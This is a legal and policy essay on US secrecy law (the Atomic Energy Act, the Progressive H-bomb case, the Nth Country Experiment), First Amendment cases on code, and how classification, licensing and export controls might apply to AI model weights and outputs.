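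The department used the procedure in June 2001, in its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001). SILEX, which Australian scientists developed in 1992, uses lasers to enrich uranium and could help make power plant fuel or material for bombs. The owners did not contest the decision. There have been very few such cases. FAS later corrected its claim that SILEX was the only one. Energy officials remembered another laser enrichment method, and some laser fusion technology from a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s.

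The 1954 Act also lets officials declassify information in this category if publishing it would not create an "undue risk" to the common defence and security, and the Department of Energy keeps a running list of what it has released. According to Mark and Scher, reasons for releasing information have included promoting civilian nuclear power and verifying arms control treaties. They add that physicists could easily have worked out much of the released material themselves.

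Prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are rare, partly because a trial can reveal more of the secret. In 2008 the government arrested Ben-Ami Kadish for passing documents to Israel, including Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him under espionage law rather than the Atomic Energy Act. Only one case has seriously tested the government's power to stop publication in advance.

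### United States v. The Progressive

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and the editors wanted to show that official secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons without protecting the country. On 27 February 1979 the managing editor sent the article to the department and asked it to check the technical details.

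Officials decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. They telephoned the editors on 1 March, met them the next day, and offered to help rewrite the secret parts. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that the magazine would publish unless the government got a court order. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

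The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. The government replied that some of it was not, and that combining scattered public facts could reveal a secret. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist who had published an article on the hydrogen bomb, supported the government in an affidavit.

At the hearing on 26 March, Warren offered the two sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives. The Press's *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) reported that the magazine's lawyer refused to compromise on press freedom. Warren, who said he had hoped to avoid setting "a dangerous precedent", then issued a preliminary injunction barring publication of the disputed parts until the case was over.

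In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren, writing for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, found that the article contained ideas vital to the hydrogen bomb that were not public. He thought it might save a medium-sized country time by letting it "by-pass blind alleys", though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. To show how long a blind alley can last, he described a French team in the late 1930s that overlooked a seemingly elementary point about chain reactions, an oversight no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

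Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but a later court could correct him, whereas wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He called this a "disparity of risk". He also distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and not covered by a specific statute. But he thought the article's danger would have justified an injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act.

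The weak point in this reasoning is that the article could lead to war only through several further steps. Warren found that publication could help some country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He treated that as "direct, immediate and irreparable" harm, although the country would still have needed years of industrial work and a decision to use the weapon. If a judge may count the worst outcome of such a chain of events, almost any restriction on a dangerous technology passes the test.

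The magazine soon had new evidence. The government had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports, which had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Both sides agreed that one report revealed what the government called the essential secret of the bomb. Newspapers and magazines had also printed parts of the story, some because of the lawsuit. On 15 June, in a second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* opinion (1979), Warren refused to lift the injunction. He ruled that the mistaken release did not put the reports in the public domain, and that the press articles were too speculative to count. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist or spy had read the reports.

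The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit never decided the magazine's appeal. In September the *Press Connection*, another Wisconsin newspaper, published a letter containing similar information by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California. The injunction did not apply to Hansen or the newspaper. The government dropped the case, and the court's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that it dismissed the appeal on 1 October. Morland's article ran in the November issue instead of the May issue.

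Officials suspected that weapons scientists had leaked secrets to Hansen, according to a press report from the time, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*. When the government moved to end the case, it also asked the court to keep protecting the secret filings it had submitted to prove that Morland's article was dangerous, because some were more sensitive than the article itself.

Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later classification decisions. Other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it, because no higher court reviewed it. No court has struck down the born secret rule. The government could cite the case to get a quick injunction, and a defendant could respond that the 1979 injunction delayed a magazine article by six months and encouraged other people to look for the secret.

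### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore, one of the government's nuclear weapons laboratories, had already tested whether keeping bomb designs secret would stop another country from designing its own. In the early 1960s American officials worried about which country would be next to build a bomb, and called it the "Nth country". In spring 1964 the laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible nuclear weapon" from public sources. Robert Selden joined a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

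According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the physicists could use unclassified literature and the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a weapons expert's reaction, even a raised eyebrow, might have revealed whether they were on the right track. The laboratory gave them security clearances anyway, because any weapon design they produced would be secret under the Act.

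The work took three years instead of the planned one year. The physicists chose the harder of the two wartime approaches, partly because it was more interesting, and finished their design in late 1966. After their last briefing, James Frank, the senior scientist who edited the report, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

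In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubts that the design was as good as people assume. The government has blacked out most of the report, including the parts that would settle the question. In the readable fragments, two Livermore reviewers disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers and considered their confidence in the bomb's power unwarranted. Wellerstein sees no evidence of success beyond Dobson's memory of Frank's remark, and guesses that the bomb would have been fairly weak, if it had worked at all.

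The documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 make complete failure seem less likely. When he introduced the later briefings, Frank said the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department announcement called the result a "workable" design. Both statements are short, and one came from the man who ran the project, so they don't answer the reviewers' criticisms. But they suggest that officials at the time believed the design would produce a nuclear explosion of some size.

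Even on the favourable reading, three physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs needed three years to design a bomb. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. The three also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers at Los Alamos did not know and which no secrecy law could have hidden after Hiroshima.

A design is also only a small part of what a country needs to make a weapon. The report estimated that a country would need about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, plus several hundred workers and $10 million a year to run them. Plutonium accounted for most of the bomb's cost. The National Security Archive still considers access to such material the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, although it agrees that design information deserves protection. Secrecy probably slows a new nuclear programme and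 leaves its scientists less confident, but a country can't build the bomb without plutonium, even if it has a perfect design.

### Whether a model can already contain Restricted Data

The Act might already apply to AI. Zhang and Henderson think that a chatbot's correct explanation of how to build a hydrogen bomb may well be Restricted Data, even if the model worked it out entirely from public physics. They rely on the *Progressive* case, where the government objected to the combination of facts, and language models are good at combining scattered facts.

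The Atomic Energy Act might apply differently to closed and open-weight models. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the answers are Restricted Data. Nobody can reliably filter the answers of an open-weight model. If users can extract nuclear secrets from the weights, the weights themselves, or the part that holds the secrets, might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the secrets there. Publishing those weights might violate the Act.

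The government would still have to show that the developer had "reason to believe" the information would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Warren more or less inferred this from the danger of the article. Zhang and Henderson think a court could make the same inference about a developer, especially one that has warned about nuclear risks, as Anthropic did in October 2024. Using such warnings as evidence would give companies a reason to stop publishing them. Energy Department officials had told the magazine's editors in person that the article contained Restricted Data, so a developer that has received no such notice has a better defence than they did.

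The rule on private information is another obstacle, because a company's model is usually private work. The Secretary of Energy can't sign a decision for every answer a chatbot gives, but could sign one for a particular set of weights. The Institute for Law & AI describes a broader approach, in which the department would declare by regulation that models below certain safety standards are likely to be able to produce Restricted Data. Developers would then need permits under the existing system for access to such data. The institute considers this somewhat unlikely, because of the First Amendment and because "reason to believe" would be hard to prove in advance.

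In practice, developers also can't fully check a model for secrets they are not allowed to know. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and offer smaller developers a way to have their models tested, since informal conversations with officials might work for only a handful of large companies. They add that the Act may override state legislation on the same subject, such as parts of SB 1047, a California bill on dangerous AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024.

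Under the Act's wording, an accurate weapon design from a chatbot is probably Restricted Data. It is much less certain that the model's weights are. The government would most plausibly use the Act to seek an injunction against one open-weight release, after its testers had found nuclear secrets in the model and told the developer. The Act would not help with a model that is dangerous because it can break into computers.

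### Whether Congress could classify AI research

Mark and Scher separately consider a new law that would let agencies classify AI research the way the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research. It would cover government, private and university work. The law would be meant to keep dangerous methods from malicious users and from developers who might build a superintelligent system that nobody could control. They call the policy sound but do not argue that it should take priority over others.

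Mark and Scher's main evidence is the nuclear record. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, nine countries have them, and there are no widely publicised reports of any other group getting one. They admit that secrecy's part in this "may be indirect". The Nth Country Experiment gives reason for more doubt than they express, because the difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium could explain much of this record.

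A better example is from around 1940, before the Act, when physicists in the United States voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Arvin Quist, in a history of classification that Mark and Scher quote, thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

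Mark and Scher acknowledge that no existing law lets an agency classify private AI research in general, so Congress would have to act. Even with a new law, an order barring a researcher from publishing would have to pass the strict test for a classic prior restraint. In the nuclear case, the government could point to what the bomb had done. Writing in September 2025, they found no comparable demonstration for AI, and they did not think that speculation about a catastrophe, however large, would meet the test.

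Enforcement would also be difficult. In 2023 secret military documents circulated in Discord chat rooms, and Jack Teixeira, an air national guardsman, later pleaded guilty to sharing them. The leak happened despite the military's system for keeping secrets. Most AI researchers work without such a system, in companies and universities in many countries, and some can test a new idea on a personal computer.

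A similar law for AI would also have to define what it covers. Hydrogen bomb designs have few other uses, so the Atomic Energy Act can restrict all of them without affecting much other science. A better training method, however, might improve a translation program as much as a hacking tool. A broad category would therefore restrict a great deal of ordinary computer science, and the evidence from patent secrecy suggests that researchers without government connections would lose the most. A narrow category would require officials to list dangerous discoveries in advance, and the list would help anyone looking for them. Mark and Scher think a scheme could borrow the 1954 Act's procedures for releasing information that turns out to be safe.

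The strongest argument for secrecy in AI is that research keeps reducing the computing power required for a given ability. A government that controlled chips but let all research circulate would therefore have less control each year. Nuclear weapons differ because a bomb needs a certain amount of plutonium or enriched uranium, however much physics is published. Classifying AI research could slow the loss of control, but only if researchers in other countries, whom American law does not bind, failed to make the same discoveries.

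## When courts treat code as speech, and whether model weights qualify

If the government stopped a developer from publishing model weights, the developer would probably sue under the First Amendment. The judge would have to decide whether weights are speech and, if so, how much justification to demand from the government. The second question may matter more, because the government can regulate speech if it has good enough reasons. The closest precedents are three lawsuits over encryption code, one over a program for copying DVDs, and a long dispute about files for 3D-printing guns.

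### The tests a court could apply

The strictest test applies to classic prior restraints. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that a judge had used to shut down a newspaper as a public nuisance. The Court recognized a few exceptions, such as barring the press from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

The Pentagon Papers case made those exceptions hard to use. Six justices sided with the newspapers but disagreed about why. Courts now quote the test from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which only one other justice joined. Stewart would have allowed a ban only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought an article on the hydrogen bomb met this test, but few other publications would.

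Licensing schemes face a more practical test. Maryland once required cinemas to get a state board's approval before showing a film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down that procedure and set three conditions for schemes of this kind:

- The government may hold up the speech only for a short, specified time.
- The applicant must be able to get a prompt ruling from a court.
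- The censor must go to court to block the speech, and must prove that the law allows it.

Judges disagree about whether the last condition applies to every licence. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the *Freedman* conditions did not apply to permits for large events in city parks, because the permit rules did not depend on what people planned to say. The Court has also held that a licensing law may not give officials unlimited discretion, so even rules that disregard the content of speech need clear standards that a court can enforce.

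The mildest of these tests comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government needed the cards to run the draft. Under *O'Brien*, a rule that happens to restrict speech is valid if it is within the government's power, serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restricts speech no more than that interest requires. The government usually passes this test. If a rule targets the message itself, courts apply *strict scrutiny*, a test the government usually fails because it requires a compelling reason and the narrowest workable restriction.

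### Karn's disk

Philip Karn sued over the State Department's refusal to clear the disk of source code from *Applied Cryptography*. He had pointed officials to three Justice Department legal opinions on free speech and export rules, but the State Department replied that those opinions were about technical information, not software.

Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the designation of an item as a defence article, so Karn could not argue that officials had misclassified the disk, though he could still argue that they had violated the Constitution.

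Richey assumed, without deciding, that the source code was speech. Karn wanted strict scrutiny because he considered the disk "pure speech", but Richey held that the government's reason for a restriction determines the test, whatever form the speech takes. The government wanted to stop foreign targets from hiding their messages and did not object to any idea in the code, so Richey applied the *O'Brien* test.

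Karn also argued that the restriction was pointless, because foreigners could already get the same algorithms from the book or the internet, and the NSA could break some of them anyway. Richey refused to consider this argument because he saw it as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy, which he would not review. His approach makes the *O'Brien* test very easy for the government to pass, since the government decides for itself whether its rule does any good. A judge who followed Richey would not let an AI developer defend an open-weight release by showing that equally capable models were already public.

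Karn appealed, but the government moved regulation of most encryption to the Commerce Department before the appeals court ruled. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the trial court because of the new rules. Like the *Progressive* opinion, Richey's opinion does not bind other judges.

### Bernstein and Snuffle

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that is very hard to reverse. He thought this was absurd, because a programmer could build encryption from a hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to show how. The source code took up fewer than four printed pages. It left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

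The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export Snuffle, including the academic paper describing it. He sued in February 1995, and four months later the department said that the paper had never needed one. The case lasted until 2003. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* gives the main rulings:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
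| April 1996 | Judge Marilyn Hall Patel rules that source code is speech and lets the case proceed. |
| December 1996 | Patel rules that the State Department's licensing scheme is an unlawful prior restraint. |
| August 1997 | Patel rules the same about the Commerce Department's new scheme and issues an injunction, which she suspends during the appeal. |
| May 1999 | Three Ninth Circuit judges uphold her decision by two to one. |
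| September 1999 | The Ninth Circuit agrees to rehear the case with more judges and withdraws the May opinion. |
| April 2000 | The Ninth Circuit sends the case back because Commerce has relaxed its rules. |
| 2003 | Patel ends the case without ruling on whether the relaxed rules are constitutional. |

The withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) is still the most detailed judicial discussion of export licensing for code. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government had argued that code is different because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher pointed out that a computer cannot run source code until a program called a compiler translates it into *object code*, the ones and zeros it executes.

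More importantly, she rejected the idea that "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" removes constitutional protection. She noted that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license speech. This example is more relevant now that people operate AI models by typing instructions in ordinary English.

Fletcher then found that the Commerce scheme failed *Freedman*. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could not go to court and could only appeal within the department, which had to answer only "within a reasonable time". Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard that hardly limited them. The government did not argue that publishing encryption code met the strict national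 security test from the Pentagon Papers case.

The rules covered only exports, but that made no difference because the court was protecting Bernstein's right to speak, including to foreigners, and the rules counted posting code online as an export. A developer could use the same argument against an export ban on model weights.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to communicate, but thought that most people want encryption code only for what it does. He would have made Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to his own work instead of attacking the whole scheme. The third judge, Myron Bright, joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

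### What Bernstein did not settle

People often cite *Bernstein* as establishing that code is speech. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* calls Judge Patel's 1997 decision "the leading case" on encryption and the First Amendment. Her decision may be influential, but it does not bind other judges. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on appeal would have bound every federal trial judge in the western states, but the court withdrew it in a two-sentence order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999).

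Even before the withdrawal, the ruling was narrow. Fletcher wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive. She objected to how officials issued licences and did not decide whether the government could restrict encryption code under a better procedure.

Bernstein challenged the relaxed rules too. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them, and said that researchers at a conference need not email officials every time they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on these assurances when she dismissed the case. According to Bernstein's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), she wrote that he could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement". McCullagh (2003) dates the dismissal to 15 October, while the Clearinghouse gives 8 July. Bernstein had won four rulings, but the government avoided a final defeat by changing its rules and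 then promising not to enforce some of them.

Mark and Scher correctly say that *Bernstein* is not binding, but they get other details wrong. They describe Snuffle as a way of finding security flaws in software, but it was an encryption method. They also say that the government withdrew the case before it could reach the Supreme Court, but the Ninth Circuit withdrew its own opinion, and the lawsuit continued for almost four more years.

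Their most important mistake is to say that the Ninth Circuit found that object code is not speech. Fletcher expressed "no opinion" on this in a footnote, because Snuffle did not involve object code. This matters for AI because model weights, which people cannot read directly, are more like object code than source code.

### Junger's website

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him he needed a licence for four of his five programs. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but might need one for an electronic copy.

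A trial judge ruled against Junger in 1998, reasoning that encryption code performs encryption rather than merely describing it. The Sixth Circuit reversed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The court noted that few people can read a musical score, but musicians use scores to communicate, and programmers use source code the same way. The court therefore concluded that the First Amendment protects source code, and that a judge should consider what the code does when deciding whether the government may restrict it.

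Unlike *Bernstein*, this ruling is still in force, and it binds federal trial judges in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Junger wanted the export rules struck down, but the Sixth Circuit instead sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the version that Commerce had issued in January 2000.

*Junger* also requires more evidence than *Karn*. The Sixth Circuit applied *O'Brien* but required the government to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them directly. The court agreed that national security can outweigh free speech, but found too little in the record to decide whether it did in that case. Under this approach, a court would need to know whether an order against one AI model would keep dangerous capabilities from anyone, given that open-weight models are only months behind the leading models.

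### Corley and the DVD program

The Second Circuit considered object code as well in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. Film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that bans publicly offering tools to bypass copy protection, and a trial judge ordered him to take the program down and stop linking to other copies.

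The appeals court agreed with Corley that computer code can be speech, even though a computer can also execute it. But it upheld the order under a version of the *O'Brien* test, because the law targeted DeCSS's function and not the information it conveyed to programmers. A recipe produces nothing until someone reads it and decides to cook, but a user who knew nothing about encryption could unlock a film with DeCSS at the click of a mouse and then send the film around the world.

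A year earlier, in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the same court had gone further. A company had sold currency-trading software and encouraged customers to follow its buy and sell signals without thinking, and the court held that the First Amendment did not protect the software in that use. In *Corley*, the court explained that this outcome depended on how the company sold the program, so *Vartuli* is weak support for the claim that object code is never speech.

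*Corley* suggests that a developer would need to do more than prove that weights are speech to win. However, Congress had banned tools like DeCSS outright, so the court did not have to consider a scheme in which officials decide who may publish. The order also did little to contain DeCSS, which people had already copied to websites in many countries.

### Printable guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, raised similar questions about physical weapons. In May 2013 it posted files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic, 3D-printable pistol. Within days the State Department told the group to remove the files while officials considered whether posting them required an export licence. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times and put copies on file-sharing sites. The department took about two years to decide that export rules covered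 most of the files, and by then the group had sued.

In 2016 the Fifth Circuit voted two to one against letting Defense Distributed post the files while the case continued. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech or whether the group was likely to win. It reasoned that the harm from wrongly blocking the files would be temporary, while files wrongly allowed online would stay there permanently. The dissenting judge thought the State Department was imposing a prior restraint on lawful speech by Americans.

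The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would probably help the government in an early dispute over model weights, because publishing them is just as hard to undo. It would also favour the government in almost any case about digital files, however weak the evidence of harm. A developer could lose months of sales or research without any court deciding its First Amendment claim.

In 2018 the government reversed its position and settled with Defense Distributed, agreeing to let the group publish and paying almost $40,000 of its legal costs. The group put files back online in late July. A few days later, several states persuaded Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle to block the settlement's permission to publish. Lasnik noted that Americans could still mail or email the files to one another within the United States, and Wilson began selling copies by mail. In 2019 Lasnik ruled that the State Department had not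 properly explained its change of policy.

In January 2020 the government moved most non-military guns, and the files for making them, from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. Commerce normally exempts published software, but it kept control over gun files posted online in a format ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. This exception covers files that let a machine make a gun with little human effort, much as the encryption rules had treated code on a disk differently from code in a book.

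Lasnik temporarily blocked part of this change too, but the Ninth Circuit overruled him in 2021. It held that Congress had barred this kind of court review for both departments' rules, so it did not decide whether gun files are speech. New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone except a licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed challenged that law on free speech grounds, and the two sides argued for years over whether a Texas or a New Jersey court should hear the case.

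### Whether weights are speech

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Rozenshtein argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct machines. Mark and Scher agree that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Programmers write source code line by line and can explain each line to a colleague, whereas training produces the weights automatically, and reading a trillion numbers reveals almost nothing about what the model can do.

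This is a strong argument against treating every release of weights as speech, but some releases have a better claim to protection. Researchers use software to study weights and work out how a model represents ideas. If they publish a small model with a paper so that others can check their findings, the weights are part of a scientific argument, as Snuffle was. A company that releases a finished product with no explanation has a weaker claim. The First Amendment might therefore protect one person more than another for publishing the same weights.

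An essay on the legal site Lawfare argues that restrictions on language models deserve strict scrutiny because the models are models of expression, or "pure speech". It rightly distinguishes them from DeCSS, which could do only one thing, while a language model mostly produces words. But Karn made a similar argument about his disk, and Richey still applied *O'Brien* because of the government's reason for the restriction. The court in *Corley* also looked at what the law was trying to prevent. A court would have to depart from that approach to accept the strongest version of the essay's claim.

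Publishing weights also makes other people's speech possible, since writers, translators and programmers can use the model without a company's permission. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that large newspapers used, although paper and ink express nothing by themselves. A developer could argue that weights, like paper and ink, are tools for producing speech. This argument would work well against a rule that singled out models for writing about politics, but less well against a rule for models that can break into computers, because the government would then be regulating a dangerous ability that comes with useful ones.

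The kind of danger may therefore affect which test a court applies. If the government restricts a model because the model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, the government has a good argument that the rule concerns function. If it restricts a model because the model explains how to make a biological weapon, the danger comes from someone reading and understanding the answers. That rule looks more like a restriction on content, so the government might face strict scrutiny. Its interest in preventing a biological attack would be compelling, but it would still have to show that the restriction was narrow and would work.

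A court could also avoid deciding whether weights are speech by assuming that they are and upholding the restriction anyway, as Richey did. This seems the most likely result for a cyber rule with clear standards and good evidence. An order that relied on secret evidence and gave no deadline would be easier to challenge, especially if the developer could show that similar models were already available.

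### API access and model outputs

An order to shut down API access would raise different arguments than a ban on publishing weights would. The company could argue that it is speaking through the model. Customers could argue that they need the service to write, or that they have a right to receive the model's answers.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, makes both kinds of argument. The Supreme Court has protected people's right to receive information regardless of where it comes from. In 1965, for example, it struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it in writing. On this view, restricting a model would violate its users' rights, even if the model has no rights of its own.

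Barthold also argues that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expressive. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that regulating the contents of documents that set out a model's values raises First Amendment problems. These arguments are most persuasive when officials try to control a model's opinions, and less persuasive when the concern is a hacking ability that the developer neither expected nor chose. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also suggested in *Moody* that a company might have a weaker claim if it left decisions about content to an AI system.

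Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that a chatbot may name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at the company disagrees, which makes it hard to call the answer the company's speech. The essay does not claim that outputs are always unprotected, and its example does not rebut the argument about users' rights. Mark and Scher take a middle position, in which the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to produce but gives the model no rights.

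If that is right, a person who publishes an essay written with a model has the same protection as any other author, but not necessarily a right to use a particular model. The government could argue that users still have other models and can write the essay themselves. Fletcher rejected this kind of argument in *Bernstein*, reasoning that the government could not require licenses for equations just because Adam Smith could write economics without them. However, she was discussing a ban on a form of expression, and a court might see a restriction on one commercial service as a smaller burden.

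Users may have to bring such a case, because a company that depends on government goodwill may prefer not to sue. In June 2026 the policy analyst Dean Ball called First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI and asked who outside the labs would have standing to raise them, in a post quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. A customer who had lost access to a specific model could identify a concrete injury, but it would be harder to prove that the loss violated the customer's own right to free speech.

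### Licensing weights without settling the question

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle wrote that it was still unclear whether weights are speech. Vagle proposed including First Amendment protections in any licensing scheme for weights anyway, which would give the scheme a better chance of surviving if a court later ruled that weights are speech.

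The *Freedman* conditions give a good idea of what such protections would involve. Suppose a law required developers to get a licence from an agency before releasing the weights of any model above a published threshold for hacking ability. The agency might have 30 days to test the model, and the developer could release it if the agency missed the deadline. To block the release for longer, the agency would have to go to court and show evidence that this model would add to the danger. A judge could review classified test results in private and decide within a few weeks.

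These protections would give the government less flexibility. It would need enough staff to test models quickly, and would have to defend its predictions before a judge. If courts later decided that weights are not speech, it would have accepted these limits unnecessarily. But developers would benefit from clear standards and a deadline either way. Patel and Fletcher ruled against the 1996 encryption rules because they had neither a firm deadline nor court review.

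A licensing scheme with good procedures could still be struck down. A judge who saw the rule as a restriction on content could apply strict scrutiny, and one who followed *Junger* would want proof that it reduced a real danger. A judge who followed *Thomas*, however, might uphold a scheme with fewer procedural protections if its standards were clear and did not depend on the content of models' output. The Supreme Court has not decided which approach applies to software that people use both to communicate and to perform tasks.

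## How export rules reach weights, outputs and remote use of AI models

The Commerce Department can use export rules to restrict a model only if somebody exports it. An export is easy to establish when chips are shipped abroad, but harder when a model stays on its owner's servers and answers questions from users in other countries.

### How the Export Administration Regulations work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the EAR a permanent statutory basis. After an older statute lapsed in 1994, presidents used emergency powers to keep the rules in force for most of the years until the 2018 Act. Section 1758 of the Act also lets BIS control "emerging and foundational technologies" (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB*, 2026).

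An exporter first checks whether its product is on the Commerce Control List, which has more than 3,000 entries according to the Institute for Law & AI. Each entry has a code, called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and helps determine which countries the product can't be exported to without a licence. Most goods not on the list, such as office chairs, can be exported to most countries without a licence.

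The company then has to consider the buyer and how the buyer will use the item. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people who need special permission to receive American goods. An exporter also needs a licence, even for an unlisted item, if it knows or has reason to suspect that the item will help someone make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Americans, including US companies, need a licence to "support" foreign weapons programmes or the military intelligence operations of certain countries, even if they export nothing. Support includes any service that they know may help these programmes or operations.

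A deemed export counts as an export to the foreign person's country, so a chip designer in Texas who shows controlled technology to a colleague from India has exported it to India. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

### Letters to a single company

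BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter in confidence, without asking for public comment. On 26 August 2022 the government used one to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, because of the risk of military use. Nvidia disclosed this to investors five days later and warned that it could affect about $400 million of sales that quarter. The letter served as a stopgap until October, when BIS issued a general rule on advanced chips. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that BIS sent Nvidia such letters again in 2025 and may use them for new AI models.

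The Nvidia letter only had to add a licence requirement, because shipping a chip to China was clearly an export. The June 2026 order also imposed a licence requirement by letter, but on a model that most customers could reach only through Anthropic's servers. Such a letter can require a licence only for something that already counts as an export, so its power over remote use depends on whether that use is an export.

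A company that receives such a letter has little recourse in court. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to challenge agency decisions as arbitrary or badly explained. The Ninth Circuit relied on this kind of exemption in the printable-gun case. A company can still argue that the order violates the Constitution or that BIS exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but courts accept the second argument only in clear cases.

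### Controls on AI software since 2020

BIS first controlled a specific type of AI software in January 2020. The rule covered programs for training a neural network to recognise objects in aerial and satellite images, and required a licence for every country except Canada. It applied only to programs with certain features, including a graphical interface for marking examples of the object, so a command-line tool that did the same job was not covered. BIS used a temporary category in which entries lapse after a year unless renewed. The control was still on the list when the Institute for Law & AI reviewed it in 2024.

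The next control was much more ambitious. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Developers can estimate this figure before they start training, using the approximation

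$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, slightly more than the limit.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum essay, points out that the *AI Diffusion Rule* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left out models with public weights. BIS also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, so the rule would have covered fewer models as open ones improved. In the rule, BIS told cloud companies that it was a warning sign if certain foreign-owned customers wanted computing power to train a covered model.

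Companies never had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Its main compliance date was 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that BIS officials were told not to enforce it.

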